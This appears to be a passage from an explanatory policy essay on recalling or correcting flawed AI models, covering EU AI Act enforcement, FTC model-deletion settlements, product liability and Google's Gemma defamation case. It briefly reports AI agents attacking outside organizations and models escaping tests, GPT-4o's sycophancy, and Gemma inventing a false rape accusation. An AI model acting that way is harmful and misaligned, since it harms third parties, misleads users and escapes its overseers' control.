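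The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

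The Commission then began to mention recalls in public. On 11 September, after reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside organizations, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 6 November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about such incidents, including how many there had been and which had affected Europe.

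Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission always starts with information requests and can open investigations later, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents to the Commission, but it had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

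Several advocacy groups wanted more, and urged EU leaders in an open letter to support every available measure, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They pointed out that the law's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. That is a good argument for evaluating models soon, but a weaker one for a quick recall, because the Commission would need to know which model was at fault and whether a smaller measure would work.

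The recall power may also fit these incidents poorly. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Withdrawal takes a product off the market and recall takes it back from customers, but a model that its developer uses only internally has no customers. The power would better suit a flaw like GPT-4o's sycophancy, if the Commission considered it serious enough.

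### American orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has gone further than the EU in one respect. It required companies to destroy models in three settlements that are often cited as precedents.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | It misled users of a photo app about facial recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Those photos, facial data it had used without consent, and models built with users' photos |
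| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | They collected data from children under 13 without parental permission | The data, and any models or algorithms based on it |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | It used facial recognition in shops without reasonable safeguards | Images of customers, and any algorithms or other products developed from them |

Everalbum's app, Ever, stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company took millions of faces from those photos, combined them with public images and used the results to develop facial recognition. It then sold this technology to businesses under the names Ever AI and, later, Paravision, according to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's JOLT Digest. The FTC's settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had trained on the photos. If the company had deleted only the photos, it would still have profited from the models. Rohit Chopra,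 an FTC commissioner, called the deletion of models an "important course correction" from earlier settlements. The FTC later voted 4–0 to make the settlement final.

WW and Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. They paid a $1.5 million penalty, and the FTC announced that they would also have to destroy any algorithms derived from the children's data. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained an algorithm on this data. So the company may have had no model to delete.

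The order against WW covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022). Complying with such an order costs little for a small app. But if a developer spent $100 million training a general-purpose model and 0.1 percent of the training data was illegal, the same wording would require it to delete the whole model, because there is no simple way to remove one document's influence from the weights. The developer would then have to train the model again without that data.

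Rite Aid's case came closest to being about a flaw in a model's behaviour. The pharmacy chain's facial recognition system misidentified some shoppers when comparing them with a database of suspected shoplifters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse* (2023). But the FTC's complaint was largely about how Rite Aid had used the system. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy, enforced image quality standards or properly trained its staff, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology*. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for five years. It disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*.

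In all three settlements, whether the company had to delete a model depended on whether it had built the model with the data in question, regardless of how accurate or reliable the model was. This follows from the FTC's job of stopping companies from deceiving people or treating them unfairly, and keeping them from profiting when they do. The settlements therefore offer little guidance on a model like GPT-4o, whose problem was what it told people. The FTC could still argue that selling a harmful model is itself unfair, but it did not need that argument in these cases.

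### The price of leaving a known flaw in place

A regulator can also change a company's decision without ordering anything, by making the company pay for the harm its product causes. The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, and member states must apply it to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a person harmed by a product can claim compensation by showing that the product was defective and caused the harm, without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

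The directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. OpenAI has argued in the American lawsuits over GPT-4o that ChatGPT is a service, but it would have trouble making that argument in Europe.

Several of the new rules make it riskier to leave a known flaw alone. A manufacturer can often avoid liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. That argument is hard to maintain for a product it still controls, such as a hosted model, once its own staff have found the flaw.

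Claimants also get more help with evidence. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. In difficult technical cases, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely. A company that discussed a flaw internally and released the product anyway might have to hand over records of those discussions.

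A simple formula shows how this could affect a company's decision:

> Expected compensation = people harmed × share who claim × share who win × average award

Suppose a flaw harms 200 people, a quarter of them file claims, and the average award is €100,000. The company pays €1 million if 20 percent of the claimants win, and €3 million if the new rules raise that share to 60 percent. A €2 million correction would then save the company money only under the new rules.

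Even today, the directive would make little difference to most of the chip flaws. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss or corruption of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a slower processor after a Meltdown patch or a bad investment based on a wrong quotient. A mental health crisis caused by a chatbot could qualify, but the claimant would still have to link it to a defect.

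Courts can consider a recall when they decide whether a product was defective, which might discourage companies from issuing one. A recall doesn't prove a defect by itself, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to describe its next rollback as an improvement.

### A senator's complaint about Gemma

A company may be unable to remove a model even if it wants to, as with Google's Gemma, a family of small open-weight models. On 30 October 2025, Blackburn (2025), a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma had defamed her. When asked whether she had ever been accused of rape, the model generated a false story of sexual misconduct during an election campaign, with the wrong year for the campaign and links to news articles that did not exist.

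Blackburn wrote that no one had ever made such an accusation. The day before, at a Senate hearing, she had described another false story generated by Gemma, one that accused the conservative activist Robby Starbuck of child rape. She asked Google to explain the errors, remove the defamatory material and "shut it down until you can control it."

By 1 November, Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try its models. According to Dataconomy's *Google pulls Gemma AI after senator says it fabricated a rape story* (2025), Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, and that it had never intended the model for consumers. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, as Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported, and the weights remained available.

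Google did not deny that the model had made false statements. In a letter reported in Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025), Google vice president Karan Bhatia called them hallucinations, the term for false statements that a model presents as fact. He wrote that all large language models hallucinate and that the problem affects people of every political view. Blackburn saw a pattern of bias against conservatives, but her two examples can't establish one. Bhatia invited her to try other names but gave no test results.

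In her reply of 19 November, Blackburn argued that the model "has not been contained", because developers had already copied its weights into hundreds of applications. She also noted that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. The comparison shows that Google could build a model that handled this question better, but not that a model as small as Gemma could do so reliably.

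She was right about containment. Google had removed the easiest way for a casual user to reach the model, which was a reasonable way to limit the problem if its diagnosis was correct. But everyone who had Gemma on their own computer still had the version that produced the false story.

Gemma models later returned to AI Studio. Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026) and offered its two larger versions there. The older models also remained available, and Google's Hugging Face page still listed the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 releases in July 2026.

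### Why downloaded weights persist

Anyone with a model's weights file can copy it perfectly and run the model without contacting the developer. In *Gemma 4*, Google advertises that the model's smallest versions work entirely offline on a phone and that the larger ones fit on a single graphics processor. Google therefore cannot remotely turn off these copies, and may not know where they are.

According to the same announcement, Gemma models have together been downloaded more than 400 million times and have over 100,000 variants. Blackburn had written that more than 200 million *people* had downloaded the model, but one person or automated program can download it many times. Even so, Google would have to find a very large number of copies.

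The variants make a correction harder. To adapt a model, a developer usually trains it further on its own examples, which changes the weights:

> Variant's weights = original weights + changes from further training

A variant may inherit a flaw from the original model, and it does not change when Google corrects the original. To get the correction, the variant's owner has to repeat the training on the corrected model and test the result. The owner may not know which version the variant came from.

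A licence can also leave a developer with no legal right to recall a model. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that gives users permanent permission to copy, change and distribute the model. Google could stop offering the model but could not take that permission back from people who follow the licence.

### What a developer can still do

The developer of an open-weight model can do three useful things about a flaw.

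- **Stop distribution.** It can remove its own download pages and ask other sites to delete their copies. Gemma 4 is available on Hugging Face, Kaggle and Ollama, so a few removals would stop most casual downloads.
- **Publish a warning.** It can explain which versions have the flaw, how to recognize it and which uses to avoid, much as a chip maker does with an erratum.
- **Release a corrected version.** It can offer this to everyone at once, for almost nothing per copy.

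Governments can also act through distributors. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images took effect. The same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps from spreading through their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Acting through distributors can make a product much harder to find, but it doesn't affect copies that people already have.

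Intel also depended on owners, and fewer than one in ten had asked for a new Pentium by April 1995. Still, each exchange permanently removed a flawed chip, because Intel destroyed the ones that came back. A model's developer can't check whether someone who downloads the corrected version has deleted the old one. Nor can anyone make a new Pentium from an old one, whereas people can go on copying a flawed model after its developer has stopped offering it:

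> Flawed copies left = copies in use × (1 − share replaced) + new copies made afterwards

If a million copies of a flawed model are in use and 90 percent of owners replace theirs, probably ten times the share who replaced their Pentiums, 100,000 flawed copies remain. Making nine new copies of each would bring the total back to a million.

Whether users switch to a corrected version also depends on what they want. A company that uses Gemma to answer customers' questions doesn't want it to make false accusations, so it will probably install a better version once it hears of one. Someone who wants a model for cyberattacks has good reason to keep an old copy with weaker safeguards. Open-weight developers therefore have to deal with dangerous capabilities before release.
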